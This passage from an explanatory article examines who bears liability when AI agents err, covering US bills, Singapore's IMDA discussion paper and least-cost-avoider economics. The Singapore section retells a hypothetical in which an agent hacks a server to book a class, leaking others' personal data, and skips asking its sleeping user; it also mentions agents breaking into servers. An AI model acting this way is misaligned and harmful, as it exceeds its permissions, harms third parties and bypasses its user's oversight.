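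The bill would fill a gap in existing hacking laws, which generally require someone to act knowingly or intentionally. That is hard to prove about a company that did not know what its agent was doing. But as described, the bill does not cover mistaken purchases.

Other bills are more relevant to the traveller's problem. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue when they cause harm (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Senator Mark Warner formally introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It is meant to make agents act in their users' best interests (DLA Piper, *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents*, 2026). Such a duty might give the traveller a claim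 if her agent had chosen the ticket for a commission, but perhaps not if it had overlooked the connection time.

It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and many of Hawley's Republican colleagues have been more concerned about competition with China.

### Singapore's midnight class

In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that examines a case in which the main victims are third parties. The paper is based on the views of more than 20 lawyers and other experts. It makes no policy recommendations and has no legal force.

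The Business Times retells an example in which a woman asks her agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The agent needs her data from a server that is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Its recorded reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but didn't because it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

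The people whose data leaked have no contract with her or her provider. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that a particular company owed them a duty of care, but the company that trained the model may never have heard of the server's owner. They would also have to show that the company was careless and that this caused the leak, which would require training data, logs and code that they are unlikely to get.

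The defendants could also argue that nobody could have predicted the harm, since a request to book a class does not obviously involve a risk of hacking. However, a court normally requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. This defence has also probably weakened during 2026, because a provider that has read about the attack on Hugging Face can hardly claim that agents never break into servers to finish a task.

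Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many such cases, though claimants would face serious practical difficulties. The group also considered strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, so victims would not have to prove fault. The main difficulties with strict liability are deciding where a company's liability should end and predicting how the rule would affect people's behaviour.

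### Who could have prevented it

Besides compensating people, a liability rule can give the party best able to prevent an error a reason to do so. Economists call the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply the least-cost avoider.

Suppose 1 in 100 tickets that agents buy has an unusable connection, which costs the traveller $300. The expected loss is then $3 per booking. The table compares four precautions using invented figures. In this example, the traveller would need a minute to check the flights and would notice half of the bad connections, while the provider's software would catch 90%. A warning from the airline would help in 20% of cases, because the agent might not pass it on. A question from the bank would prevent 1% of errors, because the bank would see only the airline's name and the price.

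| Precaution | Cost per booking | Loss prevented per booking |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller checks the flights before the agent pays | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| The provider's software checks the connection | $0.02 | $2.70 |
| The airline's website warns about short connections | $0.01 | $0.60 |
| The bank asks her to confirm the payment | $0.15 | $0.03 |

The provider's check prevents the most loss for very little money. Once it is in place, the expected loss is $0.30 per booking, so looking for the remaining errors is no longer worth $0.60 of her time. Yet US payment rules leave the loss with her unless she can prove a claim against the provider or the airline.

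As with approval requests, a precaution is worth taking if it prevents more loss than it costs. But a company that bears only a share s of the loss L saves money only when

b < sdL,

where b is the cost of the precaution and d is how much it reduces the probability of an error.

With these figures, the provider has a reason to check connections if it bears just 1% of the loss. Even without legal liability, the annoyance of a few customers might be enough. A human review that costs $2 per booking and catches the same errors is also worth its price, but it would save the provider money only if the provider bore at least about 74% of the loss. Weak liability may therefore lead providers to take cheap precautions but not expensive ones.

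Other errors have a different least-cost avoider. Only the traveller knows that she cannot change planes in a country where she needs a visa, unless she has told her agent. The airline can most easily prevent disputes about a fee that its website hides until the last page. If the agent keeps paying after she has told the bank to stop it, the bank can easily block the payments, and the payment rules give it a reason to.

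Strict liability would seem to keep the incentive to test agents, because a careful company would make fewer errors than a careless one and pay less in total. The Business Times warns that the incentive would disappear because both companies would carry the same exposure, but only the cost of each error would be the same. The incentive would weaken if victims rarely claimed or if the company were too poor to pay. Users might also become less careful if they always got their money back.

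### Principal, merchant or provider

There are good reasons to hold the principal liable. She chooses the agent, decides what it may spend and benefits when it finds a bargain. The rule is also simple, and it lets merchants accept an agent's order without investigating what she told it to do. But she can't inspect the model or correct its tendencies, and if she has to check every purchase, she loses much of the benefit of delegating. IMDA's group warned that consumers may bear most of the risk simply because they have the least bargaining power.

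Once an agent has erred, the merchant can often fix the mistake most cheaply. A shop can resell an unopened lamp that the customer may have no use for. Merchants also control their own pages, and making them pay for misleading ones would discourage the sales techniques that steer agents towards worse products. But a merchant that receives a valid order can't see the instruction behind it, and customers who merely regret a purchase have a reason to blame the agent. Large merchants can make providers cover these losses by contract, according to Mondaq, but small ones may lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks can lose its payment service, so small shops might refuse agents altogether.

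The provider sees errors across many customers and can prevent the same error in thousands of future purchases with one change. It can also spread the cost of the remaining errors over all its subscribers. This makes it the best candidate to bear the loss from errors such as the unusable connection, where the agent missed something that nearly every customer would care about.

The provider is a poorer candidate to bear the loss when the error depends on something the customer never mentioned. A provider that had to pay for every disappointment would ask more questions, raise its prices or stop offering purchases. The provider may also not control the whole agent, since one company may have trained the model and another built the tools. IMDA's paper notes that model developers shape an agent's basic abilities but know little about how people will use it, while companies closer to the user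 know more about its use but have less influence over those abilities.

One compromise is to make the provider pay unless it can show from its records that the agent followed the customer's instructions and chose reasonably where they left a gap. IMDA's group listed legal presumptions and simpler dispute procedures among the measures that need further study. A presumption against the provider would give it a reason to keep good logs and spare the traveller from proving what happened inside its software. However, the provider would write the logs itself, and a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable agent would have bought a ticket with a one-hour connection.
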